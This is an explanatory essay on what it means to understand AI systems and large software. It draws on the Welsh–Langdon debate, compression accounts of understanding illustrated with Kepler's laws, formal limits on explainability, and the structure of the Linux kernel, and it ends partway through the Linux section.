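# Can People Understand AI Systems? What "Understanding" Means When Software Already Outperforms Its Makers

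## The dispute: does anyone understand software, or AI?

People disagree about whether anyone understands modern AI systems. Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can write working programs and hold a conversation, but the people who build them often admit that they can't explain how a model arrives at a particular answer. A common reply is that nobody fully understands an operating system or the telephone network either, and people use them anyway. People disagree partly over facts about the two kinds of system and partly because they use "understand" to mean different things.

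Two computer scientists briefly stated the two positions in 2023. That January, Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor and AI start-up founder, published an opinion piece called "The End of Programming" in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). According to a later article in the magazine, Welsh expected programming to die out and most software to come from AI systems, which are trained rather than programmed. He also remarked in the piece that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". In slides for an ACM talk the same year, he called this a "dirty secret" and gave the example that language models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers discovered this by experiment rather than designing it into the models.

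The July issue carried an exchange of letters between Langdon and Welsh. W. B. Langdon works in London on programs that automatically improve other programs. In an article for general readers, Langdon (2015) described one that made software of more than 50,000 lines run 70 times faster. He objected to Welsh that no person or team understands existing large computer systems. Staff leave, the original authors may have dispersed, and the current maintainers do not fully understand what they maintain. Such systems can exceed a billion lines of code, and the world uses them every day and profits from them.

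Welsh agreed that software is complex but rejected the comparison with AI. People can read a large program's source code and work out what it does, by hand or with analysis tools, unless its author deliberately made it obscure. An AI model, he said, "is essentially just a bunch of floating point numbers", the form in which computers store decimals. He thought studying a model directly was as hopeless as trying to explain a brain by looking at its nerve connections under an electron microscope.

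Others had made Langdon's point before him. Arbesman (2017), in *Risk, Resilience, and Technological Complexity*, quoted the writer Quinn Norton as saying that no one on Earth really knows everything an ordinary Windows desktop computer is doing. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein, in a 2026 post that Tanglao (2026) quotes at length, extended the point to telephony. So many people built the telephone system, in so many layers, that no one person knows all of it. Hochstein thinks AI will make this old problem worse.

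### Programs, networks and weights

A programmer writes source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python, with names and comments meant for other programmers. For languages such as C, a program called a compiler translates this text into machine code, a long string of numbers that the processor carries out. Hardly anyone reads the machine code or needs to, because it does what the source code states. Suppose a bank's program contains a line that refuses a withdrawal when the amount exceeds the balance. If a customer complains about a refusal, an engineer can find the reason by searching the source code for the refusal message and reading that line.

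A neural network is also a program, though its source code describes little besides arithmetic. One unit of a network takes some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the output is

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where f might be the rule "replace anything negative by zero". The stored numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the weights. A network consists of a great many such units in layers, each layer feeding the next, and a large language model has billions of weights. Nothing in the code resembles the line about the bank balance. Whatever a network does differently from another network of the same shape, it does because its weights differ.

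Nobody types the weights in. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. As Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, explains, training needs an objective, which for a language model is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of an existing text. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next and computes one number, the loss L, which is larger the worse the prediction was. It then works out for each weight w whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

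w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. This method is called gradient descent, and the program repeats the step on one piece of text after another.

In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a complete program that trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python. Everything beyond those lines, he writes in *microgpt*, is efficiency. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the post, reports that the model has 4,192 weights, trains on 32,000 first names and predicts the next symbol from 27 possibilities, the 26 letters and a marker for the boundary of a name. It also reports that the loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37 after 1,000 steps. Blind guessing gives a loss of about 3.3, the natural logarithm of 27. A loss of 2.37 corresponds to a choice among roughly eleven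 equally likely symbols, so the model has learned a good deal about the patterns of letters in names. Someone who has studied the 200 lines knows exactly how training produced the weights, but not yet what any of them does.

### The recipe and the result

The program, the objective and the data make up the training recipe, and the trained network is the result. Much of the dispute over whether anyone understands AI arises because some people are talking about the recipe while others are talking about the network.

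*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) distinguishes understanding the code that defines a network from understanding how the trained network works. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects in photographs, and students can learn what those lines do. After training, the network has millions of weights. Researchers can read every weight and compute any intermediate value, so in one sense they have a complete description of the network. But Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody, including themselves, who could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog without just pointing to the weights.

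*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses the proposal to describe a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule. That description is compact only if it leaves out the dataset, which the paper concedes is not compact. Most of what distinguishes a trained network from a random one came from that dataset, and no one has taken it in as a whole. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), compared building these systems to growing a tomato, since a gardener can plant the seed, water and weed without any idea how the plant works.

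A trained network differs from a compiled program here, but by less than Welsh's reply suggests, because machine code is also a mass of numbers. inkdroid (2024), a programmer's blog, compared the downloadable file of an AI model with that of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. People trust both files to work without opening them in a text editor. But programmers can rebuild the interpreter from its source, test it layer by layer and track down a fault, and they have no such way to debug a model's logic. The blog also complains that developers don't publish their training code, which is true of many models but not all. Publishing it would help less than one might hope. Unlike source code, which explains what the machine code does, training code explains only how the weights arose, and no line of it corresponds to a particular answer.

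Engineers know which steps to carry out to train a model, but they know much less about why those steps work so well. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported on "grokking", in which a network seems to have failed to learn a task, then suddenly masters it after much longer training. It also reported that the largest models behave in ways that textbook mathematics rules out. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), the mechanisms of language models were still "highly debated" in July 2026.

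### Two arguments that pass each other

Langdon's letter rests on three premises: to understand a system, some person or team must grasp it fully; no person or team fully grasps a large software system; and the world relies on such systems anyway. If all three hold, Welsh's remark may be true of AI models, but it doesn't describe anything unique to them.

Welsh counts a system as understood if people could find out how a part of it works by looking at it. He thinks source code meets that condition and weights do not. Langdon is talking about what people actually know, so both can be right. Even if no one has read all of a billion-line program, an engineer can still work out one of its functions in an afternoon. This gap between actual and possible knowledge also appears in small projects. Willison (2026), in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern*, relays Margaret-Anne Storey's account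 of "cognitive debt", in which developers lose track of code that AI tools wrote, even though the code would be easy to understand.

Both arguments have gaps. Langdon's second premise holds almost by definition, because hardly anything is fully understood, and his third shows only that people can benefit from what they don't understand, which Welsh never denied. Welsh moves from "inspect" to "understand" in a single phrase, as if being able to inspect something were enough to understand it. Weights can be inspected too, since anyone with the file can read every number in it. The philosopher Chirimuuta notes that neural networks are for this reason not literally black boxes. A black box gives no indication of how it turns inputs into outputs, whereas the builders of a neural network know a great deal about its inside. Weights differ from ordinary code in how little people learn by reading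 them.

Some researchers reject Welsh's remark outright. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that experts do understand neural networks, because people designed and built them and know their purpose and the mathematical function they are meant to approximate. They say that calling the networks mysterious is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" and helps to sell the product. They add that every computational system, from a pendulum to a database, sometimes behaves in ways nobody can predict.

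That last point is right, so understanding a thing can't mean predicting everything it does. The suspicion about marketing fits the evidence less well. Lillicrap and Kording admitted their ignorance in 2019, years before chatbots were a large business, and used it to advise neuroscientists on what to study. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "we don't understand how neural networks work", and reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team trying to find out how they work, strongly agreed.

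Experts also know little about the methods trained networks use, even though they know the networks' purpose and arithmetic. The same gap can exist with ordinary software. Someone can know that a program puts names in alphabetical order, and know every instruction the processor can execute, without knowing which sorting method the program uses. That method determines whether sorting a hundred million names takes a second or a week. The neuroscientist David Marr called this level, between purpose and instructions, the algorithmic level. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover the methods inside trained networks, but have so far done so for only a small part of what large models do.

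Perhaps no such method exists in terms that people would recognise. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, replied to Welsh in a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM and asked why anyone should expect a dog-recognising network to contain a unit for "wet nose". People may recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head without realising it. Hill considers a network a "white box" because its workings are in full view, even though they do not fit familiar concepts. This is a good argument against looking for one particular vocabulary inside a network, but it does not show that every shorter account must fail, since people have often had to invent new concepts to describe something briefly.

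### Understood by whom, of what, and for what purpose

A claim that someone understands a system leaves three things open, and most of the contradictions above fade once a speaker fills them in.

One question is who does the understanding. Langdon considers single people and teams, but "the team understands it" is ambiguous. *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, describes how engineers divide a large system so that each needs to know only one component and its connections to the neighbouring ones. Together they may know every component while nobody understands how the whole system works, and they find this out when a failure involves several components. Welsh also allows people to use analysis tools. If tools count for source code, they must also count for weights, and the difference in kind he sees between the two becomes a difference in how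 good the tools are, which can change from year to year.

It also matters what people understand: the recipe, the whole system or one behaviour. Langdon seems to be right about the whole system, and large programs and large networks are alike in this respect. They differ most in how well people can explain a single behaviour. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer put that in, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Gyges says a model wrote him a poem on bees because he asked for it and because its data contained bees and poems, but he cannot tell what in the matrices produced those lines.

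Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, argues that we can't judge progress in explanation without first saying what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to build a better network needs the recipe. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the finished weights are of little use beyond the exact task they already perform. A lender may need a model that gives reasons, because where the law requires them for a mortgage decision, Amodei notes, it can bar a model that gives none, however accurate it is. Someone who only wants the summary doesn't need to know how the model works.

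### Reading, verifying and understanding

Welsh's word "inspect" covers at least two activities, and neither amounts to understanding. Reading means going through the parts, line by line or number by number. Verification means establishing that a result or a program is correct. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Multiplying the two numbers verifies the claim but doesn't show how that person found the factors. Conversely, a programmer may understand a program well without having noticed an error in it.

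As a working definition, a person understands something if they have a simplified account of it that lets them predict what it will do in new cases, change it on purpose, and explain it to someone else, who can then use the explanation. Requiring the account to be simplified echoes the view that to understand something is to compress it, which *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) says more and more computer scientists hold. The definition requires less than Langdon does, because it allows gaps, but more than Welsh does, because someone must have the account, not just a text they could read.

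The way to judge this definition is to test it on actual cases. Planetary orbits come first because hardly anyone doubts that astronomers understand them, so they can show what a short account has to achieve. Large programs written by people test Langdon's factual claim. Half a million lines of code written by AI test Welsh's, since people could read all of it and the question is how much that helps if nobody does. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, long enough to find out how much of their skill people can learn. A microprocessor and a small neural network, both with every part visible, can show whether complete information is enough for understanding. Welsh was writing about large language models, and the tools for looking inside them have improved since then. With computer proofs, people can be certain of a result even though none of them can follow the proof. The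 hardest case is a system that surpasses everyone who might judge it, because the judges need some way to tell that it does.

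## Kepler's laws and the idea that understanding is a shorter description

In the late sixteenth century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent about two decades recording where the planets stood in the sky, more precisely than anyone had before. A reader of his catalogue could look up the position of Mars on a past night but could not work out where Mars would be the following year. Johannes Kepler, who worked from these records, found three laws in them. Each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so a planet moves fastest when it is nearest the Sun. And the time a planet needs for one orbit depends only on the size of the ellipse:

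T² = a³

Here T is the time in years that a planet takes to complete one orbit, and a is half the longest diameter of its ellipse, as a multiple of the Earth's. For Mars a is 1.524, which gives 1.88 years, or 687 days. An astronomer can work out a planet's whole path from the laws and six numbers, which fix the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's place on it at one moment.

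Kepler could not explain why the planets obey these laws. Isaac Newton could. If a planet of mass m moves in a circle of radius r, the Sun's pull on it must equal the force needed to keep it on the circle:

GMm/r² = 4π²mr/T², and therefore T² = (4π²/GM) · r³

M is the mass of the Sun, and G is a constant of nature. The planet's own mass cancels out, so one rule fits every planet. The same equation describes Jupiter's moons if M is Jupiter's mass instead of the Sun's. Newton's laws also cover comets, tides and falling stones.

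Many computer scientists think this history shows what understanding is in general. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote in 2006 that "understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld developed a more careful version in 2018. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as saying that a person understands a subject better the more they can work out about it from a given amount of memorised information. By this measure, Kepler understood the planets better than Brahe did, and Newton understood them better than Kepler.

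### Counting the bits

Description length, the number of bits needed to state something, makes the comparison exact. Suppose someone wants to pass on a body of data D and knows a set of rules M that the data roughly follow. The cost is

L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the length of the rules and L(D|M) is the length of whatever remains to be said to a person who already has the rules. The rules compress the data if this sum is smaller than L(D), the cost of writing the data out.

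Take a string of 1,000 symbols that alternate, ABABAB and so on. Written out, each symbol costs one bit, so the string costs 1,000 bits. The instruction "write AB 500 times" costs about 30 bits in a compact code and leaves nothing to add. If 10 of the symbols break the rule, the sender must also pay for the exceptions. Information theory puts the price of an event of probability p at −log₂ p bits, which is zero for a certainty and large for a surprise. Someone who expects each symbol to follow the rule with probability 0.99 pays 0.0145 bits for each regular symbol and 6.64 bits for each exception:

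990 × 0.0145 + 10 × 6.64 ≈ 81 bits

The same sum for 100 exceptions, with an expectation of 0.9, comes to 469 bits.

| Exceptions among 1,000 symbols | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 81 | 111 |
| 100 | 30 | 469 | 499 |
| 500 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,030 |

With 100 exceptions, the rule still halves the length of the description. With 500, it predicts no better than a coin toss, and stating it wastes 30 bits. Prediction and compression go together because nobody needs to store what they can predict. For Mars, L(M) is the length of Kepler's laws, and L(D|M) is the length of the six numbers and the planet's small departures from its ellipse. The pull of other planets causes most of those departures, so Newton's law also removes many of the bits needed to describe them.

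Anyone can get rid of exceptions by writing them into the rule. That brings L(D|M) down to zero, but it makes L(M) longer by about as much and gives no help with symbol 1,001. John von Neumann reportedly boasted that with four adjustable numbers he could fit an elephant, a remark recalled by Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Freeborn therefore counts a pattern as real only if its description is shorter than a plain list of the data and also predicts clearly better than chance. The philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann make a similar correction in *Why We Care About Understanding*. What people want to keep small, they argue, is

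L(D_future|M) + λL(M)

where λ expresses how much weight someone puts on simplicity. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set it high, and an ethnographer who cares about the particulars of one culture may set it low. Since nobody has the future data, people have to minimise the sum on past data and hope that they have not mistaken an accident for a rule.

### Short descriptions that do not help

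A ZIP program compresses a text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones and giving common symbols short codes. But nobody would say that it understands the text. Queloz and Beckmann add the case of a stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The copy is much thinner and contains no new astronomy.

For this reason Queloz and Beckmann reject the claim that understanding and compression are the same thing. To understand a subject, on their account, is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. Such a model lets a person make predictions, and whatever they can predict they can also store more briefly. Compression is therefore a by-product of understanding or, in their phrase, its "representational shadow". The ZIP program and the stenographer exploit regularities only in the notation. Shorthand might shorten other texts in the same notation,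 but nobody could use it to work out where Venus will be next month. This answer seems right, and it means that a shorter description doesn't prove that anyone understands the subject, because somebody still has to find out what the description has captured.

The objection also applies to neural networks. An online forum post, *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, discusses another user's question about whether a ZIP file of a network's weights counts as understanding the network if understanding is compression. One commenter guessed that most of the reduction in file size occurs because trained weights cluster around zero in a bell curve, and the usual number format stores such numbers inefficiently. He proposed checking this by compressing random numbers with the same distribution. Another gave the example of four weights, 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785. A ZIP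 program treats them as digits, but a person who knows that they form a two-by-two matrix can replace them with "rotate by 54 degrees" (the comment mistakenly gives 36).

The post suggests that an account must also be accessible. A person who understands a network should be able to answer a question about one part of it without unpacking everything, which an ordinary ZIP file does not allow. The codes in the title come from error correction and make messages longer, so they are only an analogy. But accessibility does separate Kepler's laws from a ZIP file of Brahe's catalogue, because an astronomer can use the laws to calculate the position of Mars without calculating anything about Venus.

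Logic supplies a stranger case. Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if and only if". Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that one is enough: "not both", written A ↑ B, which is false only when A and B are both true. "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

In a logic with almost the smallest possible vocabulary, "A if and only if B" grows from three symbols to 23, not counting brackets, and reasoning becomes laborious. Queloz and Beckmann, who take the example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, reply that the total description gets longer, because L(M) shrinks but L(D|M) grows by more as every ordinary statement lengthens. They add that discovering that such a small vocabulary was possible taught logicians something about the structure of logic, so whether a compression is worth having depends on the purpose.

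Their reply is only partly convincing. A logician could define the familiar connectives once, in a few lines, and then write as briefly as before. The total length would hardly differ between the two systems, yet nobody would want to reason without the definitions. The definitions save the reader work, which description length does not measure because it counts only symbols.

Recent work on interpretability has found a similar conflict. Researchers use tools called sparse autoencoders to rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of features, hoping that each feature stands for one thing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues mathematically that, at a fixed accuracy, features closer to that ideal require a longer code, because a single mixed feature can cover two things that often occur together with a shorter code than two separate features. The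 shortest description of a network is therefore not the one people would find easiest to read.

### Skills without words and useful falsehoods

Some people seem to understand things they cannot describe. A master craftsman knows how a piece of wood will behave, and an experienced chicken sexer can sort newly hatched chicks by sex without being able to say how. Queloz and Beckmann answer that a mental model can be tacit. They argue that because the craftsman's skill carries over to wood he has never handled, he must have stored something more general than a list of past pieces. That is plausible, but they infer the compression from his success, and nobody has measured the length of what he has stored. These cases give the compression view little support, though they do not refute it. They do show that a person can predict and act well without being able to explain how.

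A different difficulty is that many of the best short accounts are false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses the ideal gas law, which students learn as

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The derivation treats molecules as tiny elastic balls that take up almost no space and do not attract each other. No such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation corrects for both assumptions with two numbers, a and b, measured separately for each gas:

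(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 24.6-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give pressures that differ by less than half a per cent. In a one-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 24.6 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 22.1. A student who knows only the ideal gas law still understands something about gases, even though the law is strictly false. Newton's mechanics is also strictly false, and a student who knows it still understands something about motion.

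Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. In one extreme example, a standard explanation of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher lists three signs that a false assumption is an idealisation and not just a mistake: it makes the account simple enough to use, it indicates what makes no difference, and it lets people concentrate on the cause that interests them. The gas law shows the second sign by setting the forces between molecules to zero. Fleisher counts these signs as evidence only when the account also predicts well, since a plain error can make an account simple too.

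Fleisher uses this to defend LIME, a method for explaining AI decisions. To explain why a network labeled a photograph a certain way, LIME covers different parts of the photograph, records the network's output for each version, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weighted sum works nothing like the network, and critics say it can offer only "ersatz understanding". Yet LIME revealed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. Anyone who learned that could predict that the program would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

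The comparison with the gas law is valid up to a point, but chemists know the conditions under which the gas law fails. A user of LIME can check how well the weighted sum matches the network on variations of one photograph, but that check reveals little about other photographs. Idealised accounts are much safer to use when people know their limits, which is often not the case for neural networks.

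People who use an idealisation leave out exceptions like those the sender stored in the example of the alternating string. They accept some errors as a result, so an account has to be judged by its errors as well as its length.

### Why people want an account they can teach

Limited memory explains why people prefer short accounts, but not why they value accounts as short as Kepler's. An expert could use a large, untidy mental model for a lifetime. Queloz and Beckmann think there is also a social reason. People have to decide whose judgement to rely on and whom to learn from. A record of past successes takes a long time to collect and may include only routine cases. It is quicker to ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis, or to ask what she would do if the patient were pregnant. Experts therefore need an account they can give in a conversation, and teachers need one that fits into a lesson.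 Queloz and Beckmann support this hypothesis by argument, not by experiment, and limited memory may matter more than they allow. But their hypothesis does explain why people so often test whether someone understands something by asking them to explain it.

Gradient descent rewards a neural network for predicting well, and ordinary training does not reward weights that a person could follow. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights so that the network won't fit chance patterns in the data, but small weights are no easier to read than large ones. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "opaque understanding" for strong prediction combined with a complexity that nobody can communicate, and they apply it to large climate models as well as to neural networks. The opposite is a historian's understanding of why a war broke out, which is easy to teach but predicts rather little.

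The phrase "opaque understanding" implies that the system itself understands its subject. Freeborn's term "fractured understanding" implies the same, but adds that a network's competence typically consists of many locally reliable pieces rather than a few general principles. Both terms describe a network's understanding of the world, which is separate from whether people understand the network. A network might contain an excellent model of protein folding while biologists have no usable account of the network and learn little about folding from it.

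### Three tests

The planetary case shows why the working definition of understanding requires prediction, deliberate change and explanation, since each of these exposes a different weakness.

Predicting new cases tests whether someone has understanding or only a stored record. Brahe's catalogue gave excellent data for the nights he had observed but no predictions for later ones. The new cases must differ from the old ones in ways that matter, because a student who has memorised last year's examination can also do well on a very similar one. The philosopher Henk de Regt, whose view Lawrence and colleagues describe, adds that people who understand a theory can often see roughly what will happen without calculating. For example, someone who knows Kepler's second law can say at once that a comet on a long, narrow orbit spends most of its time far from the Sun.

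Trying to make an intended change reveals whether someone knows only regularities. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still does not prevent one. Kepler's laws describe undisturbed orbits and cannot predict how a spacecraft's path changes when it fires its engine. Newton's laws can, which is why engineers can steer a probe to Mars. Nobody can move Mars itself, so for planets the practical test is a what-if question, such as how the orbit would change if the Sun had twice the mass.

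Asking someone for a short explanation that another person can use reveals when they have only a knack they cannot share. The test needs a listener because people can recite explanations they don't understand. If the listener can then predict or change something that they could not before, the explanation had real content.

Defining understanding in terms of abilities leads to much the same list. Philosophers often say that a person who understands must "grasp" an explanation, and Fleisher reports that several of them define grasping as a set of abilities. Alison Hills includes following an explanation, giving one, and doing both in similar cases. Angela Potochnik describes them as abilities to use information about causes, where X causes Y if changing X and nothing else changes Y.

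Queloz and Beckmann object to equating understanding with abilities. They consider understanding a state of mind and abilities the evidence for it. They also look at errors, because someone who understands tends to make errors that follow a pattern, while someone who doesn't makes erratic ones. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, since both sides would test a candidate in the same way, but it matters more if the candidate is a machine. Queloz and Beckmann trust these signs because it is hard, at least for human beings, to show them all without a mental model. A system that has stored a large share of everything ever written might pass many such tests from memory, so the tests are more reliable for people.

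### Systems with no short account

Kepler's laws describe planetary motion briefly, but Lillicrap and Kording argue that other subjects may have no short description. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. People have written instruction books on Go for a very long time without distilling perfect play into rules, and unbeatable play would take so many rules that nobody knows the number. Lillicrap and Kording call these rules "heavy tailed", meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest would still improve their play a great deal.

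Writing in 2019, Lillicrap and Kording expected networks that deal with the everyday world to resemble those that play Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. No principle implies these facts, so a network has to store them more or less one by one. At the time, researchers could not readily shrink networks that recognised objects in photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not read the shrunken networks either.

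Physicists describe a gas with a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, even though it has far more molecules than any network has weights. Neuroscientists sometimes hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the summary works for a gas because its molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Brain cells, however, may each be different and carry traces of a lifetime. The units of a trained network also differ, and their differences come from the training data, so the argument applies to them too.

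Go is in one respect a weaker example than it seems, because a short program for perfect play does exist. It would state the rules and add an instruction to try every possible continuation to the end. The program would fit on a few pages, but no computer could ever finish running it. Stephen Wolfram uses the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose outcome nobody can learn without running them step by step. Go seems to lack a short account that a player can use in the time available, though this reflects only what people have failed to find so far. Lillicrap and Kording concede that many seemingly impossible things turned out to be possible. Only experience can show how much people can learn from machines that play better than they do, and most of that experience comes from chess.

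One limit follows from the definitions alone. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes f. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI system as such a function and an explanation of it as a simpler function g that approximates f. If K(g) is smaller than K(f), then g must differ from f on at least one input. If g gave the same output as f for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, and it would be shorter than the shortest program that computes f, which is a contradiction.

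Few strings have a description much shorter than themselves. There are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of up to k bits, and each describes at most one string, so among all strings of 1,000 symbols A or B, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Trained networks are not random strings, since they learned from data full of regularities, but the count does not show which of them have short descriptions. There is also no general method for computing K(f). The number of weights gives only an upper limit, and failing to find a short description of a network does not prove that none exists. Some researchers instead write a proof about a network's performance and measure its length.

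Rao's proof doesn't establish how often or how badly a short account errs. In the string with 10 exceptions, the 30-bit rule alone gets about 1 symbol in 100 wrong. With 100 exceptions, it gets about 1 in 10 wrong. For an AI system, the single guaranteed difference could be on an input that no one will ever enter, or on one where an error would kill someone. Rao also gives bounds for functions whose output changes only gradually with the input. The length of an account can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, but only polynomially with the accuracy required. An account can be much shorter if it covers only a limited range of inputs, as LIME's accounts do. These bounds hold for the whole class of functions, and a particular function in it can be far simpler.

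A more recent result brings in how well the system performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold: the task is complex, the system does it well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret the explanation. They use shortness as a stand-in for the last condition, because a short explanation may still be unreadable but an extremely long one certainly is. In words, their inequality is

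(average surprise at the correct output) + (length of a faithful explanation) ≥ (average complexity of the output, given the input)

apart from small terms. The left side has the same form as L(D|M) + L(M). A person who has the explanation can reconstruct the correct output from a message as long as the surprise, so the two together cannot be shorter than the shortest description of that output. If the system performs well, the surprise is small and the explanation has to supply the rest.

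The inequality is weaker than the conclusion drawn from it suggests. An output's complexity can hardly exceed its length, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a typical output. It requires almost no explanation for a program that replies with a single sentence, though it may require a long one for a program that produces images or long documents. Complete faithfulness is also a severe standard, since the explanation must let someone compute the probability of every possible output as precisely as they like. Kepler's laws don't meet that standard because they ignore the planets' pull on one another. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. People then have to find out which parts matter for each system and how large the remaining errors can be.

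## Large programs written by people

Nobody designed the planets to be easy to describe, but programmers can design a program that way. They decide how to divide it, and they can choose the parts so that a reader needs only a few of them at a time. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that they have no alternative. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) he started from a simple sum. If a program has N parts, and each part is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly

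P = p^N

If a program has 1,000 parts and each is independently correct with probability 0.99, the probability that the whole program is correct is about 0.00004. Even at 0.999 per part, it is only 0.37. Testing can't establish that the program is correct, because there are too many cases to try. Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and trying them all at the speed of the machines of his day would have taken more than 10,000 years. Programmers therefore have to convince themselves that a program is correct by reasoning about its text, and they can do that only if its structure keeps the reasoning short.

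In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra thought the effort of understanding a program need only grow in proportion to its length, provided that programmers use abstraction. Someone reading one part can then rely on a brief statement of what the other parts do and ignore how they do it. The common belief was that the effort grows with the square of the length. That belief has some basis, because if any part may affect any other, a reader has many pairs of parts to check. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 1,000 parts form 499,500.

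David Parnas showed the same year that some divisions achieve this and others don't. He took a program that reads lines of text, produces every rotation of the words in each line and sorts the results. Most programmers would have made each step a separate part, or module. But then every module would depend on how the lines are stored, and changing the storage would mean changing them all. Parnas put the stored lines in a module of their own and let the others fetch words only by calling its functions, known together as an interface. A programmer could then change the storage by rewriting that one module.

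### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system and shares the processor, memory and attached devices among the programs on a machine. It runs on most servers and every Android phone. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* puts version 7.3, released in October 2026, at 41,019,555 lines, of which 30,962,306 are code and the rest are comments and blank lines. Other counts differ because they include different files. sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* counts every file in the project and reports 43.2 million lines for version 7.2.

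Textbooks on code inspection recommend reading no more than about 200 lines an hour. At that pace, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need 86 years to read the code of version 7.3 once. Reading the 455,000 lines that developers added in the first weeks of work on version 7.4 would take the same person more than another year. Langdon's claim therefore holds for this system regardless of the reader's skill.

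The total does exaggerate the difficulty. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the code consists of drivers, which operate particular devices. ETN's *Linux-ydin paisuu yli 41 miljoonaan riviin* reports that files for AMD's graphics hardware alone make up about 16 per cent of the lines. A large share of those lines are lists that name locations in the hardware, which people consult but have no reason to study. Any one computer also uses only a small fraction of the drivers.

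Linux 7.3 contains changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors, according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*. They can work at the same time because they have divided the kernel into areas, each with maintainers listed in a file in the source code. A developer sends a change to that area's maintainer, who checks it and passes it upwards, sometimes through several levels. Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel* describes the networking maintainers collecting work from smaller groups before sending it to Linus Torvalds, who began the kernel in 1991 and still releases each version. Torvalds watches the overall pattern of changes. In one weekly announcement, quoted in Phoronix's *Linux 7.3-rc6 Released*, he said that half of the week's changes were driver fixes, as usual, whereas the week before had looked slightly odd.

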